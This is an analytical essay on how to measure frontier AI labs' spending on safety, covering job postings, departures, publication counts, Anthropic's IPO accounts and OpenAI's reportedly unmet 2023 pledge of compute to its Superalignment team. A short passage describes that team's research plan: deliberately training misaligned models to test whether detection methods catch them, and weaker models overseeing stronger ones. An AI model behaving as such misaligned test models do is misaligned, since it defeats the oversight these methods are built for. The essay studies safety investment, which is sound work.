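A lab's safety fraction can fall while its safety work grows, if the rest of the lab grows faster. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the labs' open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute. Over the previous year, the share of openings for selling products and helping customers use them had risen from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

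The job-posting figures include no separate share for safety, but they allow a rough upper limit on OpenAI's hiring of safety researchers. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which made up 3 percent of its listings, so it had roughly 700 openings in total. About 50 of these were in research of any kind. Unless OpenAI listed many safety jobs outside research, it was advertising for at most a few dozen safety researchers.

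Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, including 500 researchers, and 100 of the researchers work on safety. It then hires another 1,000 people in the proportions of Anthropic's postings, which makes 120 of them researchers, and assigns a fifth of those researchers to safety. Safety staff grow from 100 to 124 and remain 20 percent of researchers, but they fall from 5 percent of all employees to about 4 percent. A newspaper could report that drop as a retreat from safety, even though it happened only because most of the new hires work outside research, in jobs such as sales.

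Job listings are an uncertain guide to hiring, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. One listing may lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Labs may also recruit some senior researchers without advertising.

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are harder to explain as a change in the denominator. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety (keeping future human-level systems from causing a catastrophe) and about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo thought those leaving were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

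An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but gave no staff number. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and gave his figures from memory or from contacts. But Goldman names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team that OpenAI then closed, so a total of about 14 departures is believable.

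Kokotajlo's estimate shows how many of one group of 30 stayed. It doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired during the same months, so OpenAI could have had more than 16 AGI safety staff in August. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Other employees were working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models and were never part of the 30.

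These people also resigned, and nobody reported that OpenAI had dismissed them to save money, so their departures are weaker evidence about its willingness to pay for safety than a budget cut would be. The reasons they gave are more informative. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he meant that managers turned down the team's requests, that would help set an upper limit on what OpenAI was willing to pay.

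Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote that it is hard to let values govern what an organisation does. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users dependent. The resignations got a lot of attention, but two people are a tiny part of either workforce, and people who publish their resignation letters are probably not typical of those who leave. Any tally of "safety departures" would probably include Hitzig, though her complaint wasn't about alignment research.

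Headcounts also count a team's leader and its newest member equally. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, he gave up the post and became an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. His move would lower a count of safety staff by one.

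### When a team closes and its people stay

Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams (*OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

This team probably did not work on aligning models, despite its name. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A careful count of alignment researchers might have left out all seven members, while a LinkedIn search for "alignment" might have included them and then recorded a loss of seven when they changed teams.

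In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff into existing teams, where they would handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

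Constantin (2026) updated *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article on the team's reported closure, to include OpenAI's denial. The report and the denial could both describe nearly the same arrangement, with specialists working in separate areas under a single head, and whether to call that a team is partly a matter of wording. Whether the same people still do the same tests matters more for safety, and neither a closure nor a denial settles that.

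The labs made a similar argument in reply to Olson. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that many more than 119 people had the job of reducing risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind's spokeswoman said an extensive team contributed across the company. OpenAI said only that it had large and growing teams working on safety.

There is a good case for spreading safety work across a lab. Someone who filters training data or designs the rewards used in post-training can do a lot for alignment without a safety title. Safety staff who sit with the product engineers may also hear about a problem earlier than a separate team would. But work spread this way is easier to cut without anyone noticing. If 500 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, that is equivalent to 50 full-time staff. If they drop that work to meet a launch deadline,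 the lab loses all of it with no change to its organisation chart.

Records of how staff spend their time would be the most direct test. A lab could give an auditor the hours that staff outside its safety teams spent on defined safety tasks before and after a reorganisation. If the total held steady or rose, the lab's claim would be right. It would also help to know what particular people do, such as whether the seven Mission Alignment employees were still doing any work related to the mission six months after OpenAI moved them, or had become ordinary product staff.

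Safety staff could lose authority without any change in their hours, so an auditor would also need to know who can delay a release and whether that person's manager is responsible for releasing on time. Unclear responsibility can also cause problems. The Washington Post reported that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns about Grok. A count of the people on both sides would have overstated how well protected the two companies were.

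If a lab breaks up its testing team but still checks its next few models just as thoroughly for dangerous abilities, the testing work has probably continued. A fall in quality would be harder to interpret, because a rushed schedule could also cause it. All the staff counts here predate the transfers of employees to safety work that labs have announced since July 2026, so an auditor starting now would need a new baseline.

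### Papers as a substitute for headcounts

Publications are easier to count than staff because labs put them online with dates. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023.

A program collected the titles and dates, and a language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. A title rated 45 percent likely to be about safety, 30 percent capabilities and 25 percent something else would therefore not count as safety, even though safety was the most likely category.

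The study then estimated, separately for each lab, the probability that a publication from a given date was about safety. The estimate follows a line of straight segments, whose slope can change as the lab's output changes. The 90 percent confidence intervals around the line allow for chance variation from small numbers of publications.

The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic it fell clearly, which surprised the author. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that judging only by current output, someone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

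The ranking of the labs could easily be wrong, because their intervals overlap or nearly overlap. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year. If three of six posts in one year are about safety, a rough 90 percent interval for that year's underlying share runs from 16 to 84 percent. Fitting a line across several years narrows the interval, but only by assuming that the share changes smoothly.

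The intervals also don't account for posts the program never collected. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site, and the program seems to have collected posts only from the main research page. If alignment researchers gradually moved their posts to the other site, the measured safety share would fall even if they were publishing more. This could explain a good part of the decline in Anthropic's share, but it is impossible to say how much without the missing posts.

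The author suggests another innocent explanation, that the people who build Anthropic's products have started publishing more. Suppose a lab publishes ten posts one year, eight of them on safety, and later publishes 40 a year, 16 of them on safety. Its safety output has doubled, but the safety share has fallen from 80 to 40 percent. Hiring a sales force lowers the safety share of staff in the same way. The falling safety share of Anthropic's papers is therefore compatible with its lead in Glass.ai's staff count, especially since that count covers a single point in time rather than a trend.

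Comparisons with Google DeepMind are weaker still. A list of papers has a much lower bar for inclusion than a company's website, so the lists contain different kinds of work. The author thinks DeepMind's share is probably closest to the share of time its researchers spend on safety. But DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its frontier models, so its papers on subjects like biology and the weather lower its safety share without reducing its alignment work.

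Secrecy about capabilities research can make a lab's published papers greatly overstate the share of its work that is about safety. Labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, because rivals would use it. If a lab has ten safety projects and 90 capability projects, and it publishes eight of each, half of its papers are about safety, though only a tenth of its projects are. A lab that became more secretive about capabilities would seem to be putting a growing share of its effort into safety.

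Secrecy about safety work lowers the count of published papers. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could appear. The publication study's author has heard from safety researchers at DeepMind who seem to find it harder than others do to get resources or permission to publish. Much safety work also never becomes a paper. Protecting model weights from theft is best done quietly, and monitoring for misuse produces internal reports at most.

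The study also gives every publication the same weight, so a short blog post counts as much as a year's work by 20 people. The author suggests counting preprints, which are papers posted before formal review, and weighting each one by its number of authors. That would clearly improve the count and include labs that don't keep a tidy list of their research. It still wouldn't show how many people work on capability research that labs don't publish, and without that number outsiders can't work out what share of frontier research goes to safety.

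## Money: company accounts and outside grants

Company accounts should be better evidence than LinkedIn profiles, because auditors check the yearly figures and shareholders can sue over false ones. Anthropic became the first standalone frontier lab to publish its accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public in 2026. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This includes the prospectus, which US law requires before such a sale and which describes the company's business, finances and risks. A week later, Anthropic added unaudited results up to the end of September.

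### What Anthropic spends

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | January to June 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| All operating costs | 12.7 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure (part of operating costs) | 7.3 | 9.0 | 18.8 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Operating costs for 2026 are revenue plus the operating loss.

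Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, not spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that the company had borrowed through notes that investors can swap for shares. When the company's value rose, the notes became more valuable too, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

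Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than half of its operating costs, according to R&D World. Most of that was compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of compute went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with $2.38 billion for serving paying customers.

Tom's Hardware lists three main costs: serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. It gives no separate figure for safety, and neither do Reuters or Sacra. R&D presumably includes the pay of both alignment researchers and the people who make Claude more capable. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that between training, research and customers.

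### What Anthropic tells investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and a few concern the cost of safety. In Sacra's paraphrase, stronger safeguards can limit where Anthropic offers its models or delay their release. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic may discover a model's abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another warning, that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures. None of these accounts gives an amount.

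Some safety spending also protects the business. Anthropic warns of more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" if its models develop faster than its safeguards, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence of how seriously it takes safety. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and long lists are common, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic is downplaying both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also infers that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company selling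 shares has an obvious reason to play down such sacrifices, so its managers may be willing to accept more than the prospectus suggests.

The cover page states that profit isn't the only aim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This legally allows them to accept a cost for safety, but it doesn't set a minimum amount to spend.

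Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Strictly enforcing its rules would put that revenue, $1.7 to $2.3 billion, at risk. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic would want to stop them for commercial reasons anyway.

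The other figure is the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay in the 12 months after September, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It owes many suppliers a minimum whether or not it uses their chips. Delaying a model therefore postpones income but not those bills, although Anthropic can use some of the chips to serve other customers in the meantime. The bills could soon matter more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the November amendment that AI may "imminently" be speeding up its research enough to trigger extra safety rules under its own policy.

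### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. The writer Ed Zitron published them, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarizes them as revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute at the time. The summary gives no figure for safety spending, and one can't be worked out from the total costs.

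Alphabet and Meta have published accounts for many years, but these are even less useful here because each company reports a single R&D total for all its businesses. Alphabet's covers search and driverless cars as well as Google DeepMind, and Meta's covers social networks and headsets. Even if an outsider knew what Google DeepMind spent on alignment, that amount as a share of Alphabet's total would depend mostly on how much Alphabet spent on R&D in its other businesses.

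### Turning a headcount into a payroll

Anthropic's R&D total makes a rough estimate possible. The share of research spending that goes on paying safety staff is

share = *N* × *c* / *R*

where *N* is the number of safety staff, *c* is the yearly cost of each, and *R* is yearly R&D spending. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in early 2026. Doubling the first-half R&D figure gives $19.5 billion for *R*. If each person costs $1 million a year, the payroll is $119 million, or 0.6 percent of R&D.

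The $1 million is an assumption, and anything from $0.5 million to $3 million seems possible. The low end covers a good salary and overheads but few shares, and Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Sacra puts the company's adjusted profit for the third quarter at 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, but it officially lost $0.6 billion. Charges for matching employees' donations account for $2.0 billion of that $3.1 billion gap, and the remaining $1.1 billion is probably mostly pay in shares. That remainder is equivalent to more than $800,000 a year for each of the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi found in the prospectus.

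R&D spending other than compute was at most $3.8 billion in the first half of the year. If half of those 5,300 people worked in R&D, that would be nearly $2.9 million per person per year. Some of the money must have gone to data and software, so $3 million a year is probably too high an estimate for an average researcher.

The headcount matters at least as much as the pay. A narrower count from September 2025 found 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic. Glass.ai's count, however, may now be too low, because Anthropic had about 2,000 employees at the time of its search. If safety staff stayed at 6 percent of the company as it grew to 5,300 employees, there would now be about 315 of them.

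| Safety staff | $0.5 million each | $1 million each | $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 technical safety researchers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 119 people in any kind of safety work | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 315 people, if safety grew with the company | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The highest estimate is nearly 50 times the lowest. Doubling either the headcount or the cost per person doubles the share, and doubling R&D spending halves it. The $19.5 billion R&D figure is probably too low for 2026, because Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter than in the first two combined. If R&D spending reached $30 billion, the middle estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 percent.

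All these percentages leave out the compute that safety staff use, while the R&D total includes compute for all staff. For a given headcount and rate of pay, they are therefore lower bounds on the share of R&D spending that goes to safety staff. Compute is at least 61 percent of Anthropic's R&D spending. If safety staff use it in the same proportion as their colleagues, the company spends about $1.56 on their compute for every dollar it pays them, and the middle estimate rises from 0.6 to 1.6 percent. But 1.6 percent could be too high for alignment alone, because some of the 119 people counted work on security or moderation.

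Even so, Anthropic's safety spending probably falls short of the third of R&D budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for, which would be $6.5 billion of Anthropic's $19.5 billion. Its safety staff have a payroll of $119 million, so they would have to use about $6.4 billion of compute a year to reach that total. That is around half of what the company spends on compute for training, research and internal use. Safety work by people outside the count would make up some of the difference, but it would take a very large amount of such work to close the gap.

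### Money for researchers elsewhere

Labs also pay for safety research by people they don't employ. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. An even split would give each project about £450,000, which could pay a small academic team for a year or two. OpenAI's contribution was roughly 0.02 percent of its 2025 costs.

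In December 2023, an earlier OpenAI scheme, the Superalignment Fast Grants, offered $10 million for outside work on aligning very capable systems. OpenAI launched it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the full amount shouldn't count as OpenAI's own spending. Anthropic runs a fellowship programme that pays outside researchers to work on safety projects for several months. Adding its cost to the payroll estimate could count some people twice, because Glass.ai's search included fellows on temporary contracts.

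Much larger sums go to other causes. Anthropic has committed $200 million to working with governments to study AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That research won't make a model do what its developers intend. Anthropic (2026) has also announced $10 million for Canadian AI research, which could include work unrelated to alignment.

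The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, made the biggest commitment in October 2025, pledging $25 billion for health and curing diseases and for "AI resilience". OpenAI compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. This suggests defending society against AI more than changing how models behave, though it could include some alignment research. OpenAI didn't say how much each cause would get or when the money would be spent. The $25 billion is therefore not comparable to the £5.6 million in alignment grants.

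Money recorded in a company's accounts may not have reached anyone. Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations is about 270 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, but it is non-cash, and the donations can go to many kinds of charities. Anthropic has also issued shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. They would be worth about $63 billion at the $74 a share that Mint uses, but they remain within the Anthropic group until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away.

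A fair tally of outside alignment funding would therefore count only money that researchers have received and list promises separately. That total would probably be small compared with the labs' own safety payrolls. The whole Alignment Project, including money from other funders, is worth less than a third of the middle estimate of Anthropic's safety payroll, $119 million, and will take more than a year to spend.

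### What a safety figure would have to define

Accounting rules sort costs by their role in the business, such as serving customers or developing products. Research to make a model safer falls into the same category as research to make it more powerful, so companies have no need to record which is which. A new US rule will require public companies to break down their main costs further, starting with annual reports for 2027. Those reports will show how much of R&D spending is employees' pay, which would improve the payroll estimate, but safety staff's pay will still be included in that total.

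The sales a lab loses by holding back a finished model are even harder to find, because they reduce its revenue but aren't recorded as a cost.

To publish a useful figure, a lab would have to say which work it covers and count alignment separately from misuse safeguards, security and moderation. It would also need rules for counting staff who spend only some of their time on safety, and work that has two purposes. If a $100 million training run makes a model both more helpful and safer, for example, the lab could count all of the cost, half of it or none. The best rule is probably to count what the lab would have saved by leaving the safety work out, because that matches the definition of alignment cost. If the run would have cost $90 million without the safety examples, the figure would be $10 million.

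The lab would also have to report grants when it pays them, state the R&D total it is comparing against, and use the same method every year, all of which an auditor could check.

Compute would be harder to price. Anthropic pays much less for chips under long contracts than for chips it rents at short notice, so the same experiment could have two quite different costs. Neither price includes the revenue Anthropic could have earned by using the chips to serve customers, whose demand it says exceeds the compute it has. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to alignment research could cost the company several times what its accounts would record.

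## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment and pledged a fifth of its compute to the problem the team was meant to solve. Because the pledge was a share of the total, OpenAI didn't have to estimate what its chips were worth. It closed the team ten months after founding it. Outsiders know more about this pledge than about most safety budgets because people who worked on the team later told reporters how much compute it got.

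### The wording

The team was to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI expected training based on human judgements to fail for such systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets out a plan to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems. Other AI systems would help judge this system's work during training. The team would then search the trained system for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods could catch them. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, gave themselves four years.

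In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. "Secured to date" means that compute it bought later doesn't count. "Over the next four years" could mean a fifth of the compute secured by then at all times until July 2027, or an amount that adds up to a fifth by that date.

The pledge was also for work on superintelligence alignment in general, not strictly for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said this work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and other risks.

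Journalists read the promise differently. The Decoder took it to mean 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The difference could be large, because labs sign contracts for chips years ahead. Leike said at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

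The pledge seems to have helped OpenAI keep researchers before it had delivered any of the compute. Leike told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated the company for the New Yorker in April 2026, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." Their article, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, values the pledged compute at potentially more than $1 billion. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked of endowing a prize for alignment research before switching to the idea of an in-house team in spring 2023.

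### What the team received

Kahn (2024) gave the first detailed account in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, after speaking to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never allocated the pledged compute. The team instead got a share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that share never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

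Between budget meetings, researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips blocked its more ambitious ideas.

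The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI had probably promised more than it was ever willing to give. If the shortage began in November, it was partly a result of Sutskever's side losing the boardroom dispute.

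Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities until "we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder, so his complaint about "shiny products" was at least partly about resources. He gave no figure, but he led the team and made the claim under his own name. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* quotes a TechCrunch report in which someone on the team said that OpenAI often denied the team's requests.

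OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and would change the paperwork. The threat of losing shares still helps explain why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous.

The New Yorker article put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In the passage that thezvi quotes, that figure comes from four people who worked on or closely with the team, and the detail about hardware comes from one of the team's researchers. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

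People on the team would have known how much compute they asked for, how much they got and which machines it ran on. They were less likely to know how much the whole company had, so "1 to 2 percent" may be an informed guess. The two articles also probably share some sources, so the six people in 2024 and four in 2026 shouldn't be counted as ten separate sources. But an error about the company's total is unlikely to mean that OpenAI kept its pledge, because the researchers would have had to overestimate its compute tenfold for a reported 2 percent to have been 20 percent.

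### OpenAI's replies and the trial

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a public post, thanking him and promising to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to put more emphasis on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theories about how to make much more powerful models safe. That view is defensible, but it is also a reason to give a team like Superalignment less compute than OpenAI had promised.

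The company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was closing the team and reassigning them. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, it said it had moved them into its wider research arm. Whatever its merits for research, the change made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose compute budget could be compared with 20 percent.

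OpenAI disputed part of the New Yorker's account. In the passage thezvi quotes, the denial follows the claim that researchers believed the company was saving its better chips for work that made money, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI also disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the alignment team still exists and is among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. He is on that team, so he should know, but he gave no number. thezvi accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work but thinks most of it helps with present and near-future models and won't be enough for superintelligence.

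Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced better evidence. Musk, who helped found the company, claimed its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. In May 2026 the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, a team separate from Superalignment that studied the risks of human-level AI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become more focused on products and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work these teams did. She also said she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams were to close. Kahn had reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, so the later date probably applies only to her own team.

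Campbell testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her, so in that respect her evidence is stronger than anonymous interviews. But she worked on a different team and may never have seen Superalignment's compute budget, and the newspaper's account of her testimony doesn't mention the 20 percent. Superalignment's plan needed computing power, but under cross-examination Campbell said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", though she agreed that commercial AI products need it.

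The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), finding that he had sued too late (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had neglected its mission, let alone whether it had kept its promise about compute.

### Did 1 to 2 percent break the promise?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent a year for four years, or 5 percent a year over the same period. It might also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

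To compare these readings, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Suppose also that its total compute triples each year, to 300 units in the second year, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The tripling is chosen to show the effect of growth.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed over four years | Share of current compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
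|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 80 | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 14% | 20 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 800 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

By the fourth year, OpenAI could keep the 5-percent version of its promise with about 0.2 percent of its compute. Many people who heard "20 percent" in 2023 probably imagined something closer to the last row, which requires forty times as much compute in total.

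How much "20 percent each year" and "5 percent a year" differ also depends on what "compute" measures. If OpenAI had bought 400 units of chip time to use evenly over four years, a fifth of it would be 80 units, or 20 a year. Those 20 units would be 5 percent of the whole purchase and 20 percent of the 100 units available that year, so both readings would give the same amount.

The team existed only in the first year. If OpenAI's total compute had stayed at 100 units, a 1 to 2 percent share would have given the team 1 to 2 units a year, while the yearly readings of the pledge required 5 or 20. If OpenAI's compute was instead growing steadily at a threefold yearly rate, it averaged about 164 units over the team's ten months, and the team's share was 1.6 to 3.3 units a year. That is still too little for either yearly reading, but it is enough for the version that leaves most of the compute until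 the end.

The old hardware could make the shortfall worse. If newer chips are three times as fast, a team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, has only about 0.7 percent of the computing power when everyone else has new ones. But OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023, so giving the team older chips was not in itself a breach.

Over the full four years, a steady 1 percent of OpenAI's growing compute would total 40 units in this example, twice what the 5-percent reading requires. A steady 2 percent would total 80 units, the same as "20 percent each year", although nine tenths of it would come in the last two years. OpenAI has until July 2027 and can count work by other alignment teams, so it could still meet the pledge on some readings. It may already have met the weakest ones if roon is right about how much compute his team gets.

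### What the refusals show

The refusals matter even if OpenAI technically kept its promise. Saving most of the compute for later would have been reasonable, since the plan was to build an automated researcher first and only then run it on a vast scale. But a company following that schedule would presumably have told the team when to expect its compute. Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver the compute later.

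The refusals also put an upper limit on how much compute OpenAI was willing to give the Superalignment team. The team had experiments it wanted to run and had received far less than the pledged 20 percent, but OpenAI's leaders preferred to use the chips for something else. It is therefore hard to argue that the team got little compute because its work needed little, or because its researchers had run out of things to try.

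Spread evenly over four years, the New Yorker's $1 billion valuation comes to about $210 million for the team's ten months. If the team received 1 to 2 percent instead of 20, its compute was worth roughly $10 million to $20 million. The true amounts could be well above or below these, because the valuation is loose and the percentages may be shares of different totals.

This evidence would be stronger if the size of the refused requests were public. The sources also don't report what McGrew and Murati thought of the proposed experiments, which they may have expected to fail. But the managers had an unusually strong reason to approve the requests, because OpenAI had publicly promised the compute. They reportedly kept refusing, which suggests that they valued other work much more.

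### How the pledge changed

In 2024, after Leike's criticism, Altman said OpenAI would put at least 20 percent of its computing resources into safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. He presented this as the original commitment, but it differed in important ways.

| | July 2023 | Altman in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
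| Share of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | The company's computing resources |
| Period | Four years | None given |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | Safety work across the whole company |

If "computing resources" means all the compute OpenAI has at any given time, the new promise is much bigger. It is also much easier to meet, because it covers many more kinds of work. In 2023 OpenAI described work on ChatGPT's safety and on preventing misuse as additional to the pledged research, but a year later that work could count towards the 20 percent.

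Suppose a lab uses half its compute to write answers for customers, and a safety filter checks every answer using a tenth as much compute as it took to write. The filter alone uses 5 percent of the lab's compute, a quarter of the target. Testing new models and training them to refuse harmful requests would add to that. Filters and tests are worth having, but a lab could reach 20 percent this way without using any compute for research on controlling a system smarter than its makers. The 2023 promise mainly benefited a research team, whereas the later version could mostly benefit the safety of products the lab was already selling.

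OpenAI's website still mentioned the Superalignment team two years after the team closed. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies, captured OpenAI's safety page on 12 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, OpenAI wrote that it had established a Superalignment team, "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". The page omitted the original pledge's limits, "secured to date" and "over the next four years". ConductAtlas notes that the page doesn't specify how OpenAI measures the compute, what period the commitment covers, or how anyone could verify it. The page may be old text that nobody took down, which would suggest that OpenAI wasn't using it to allocate compute.

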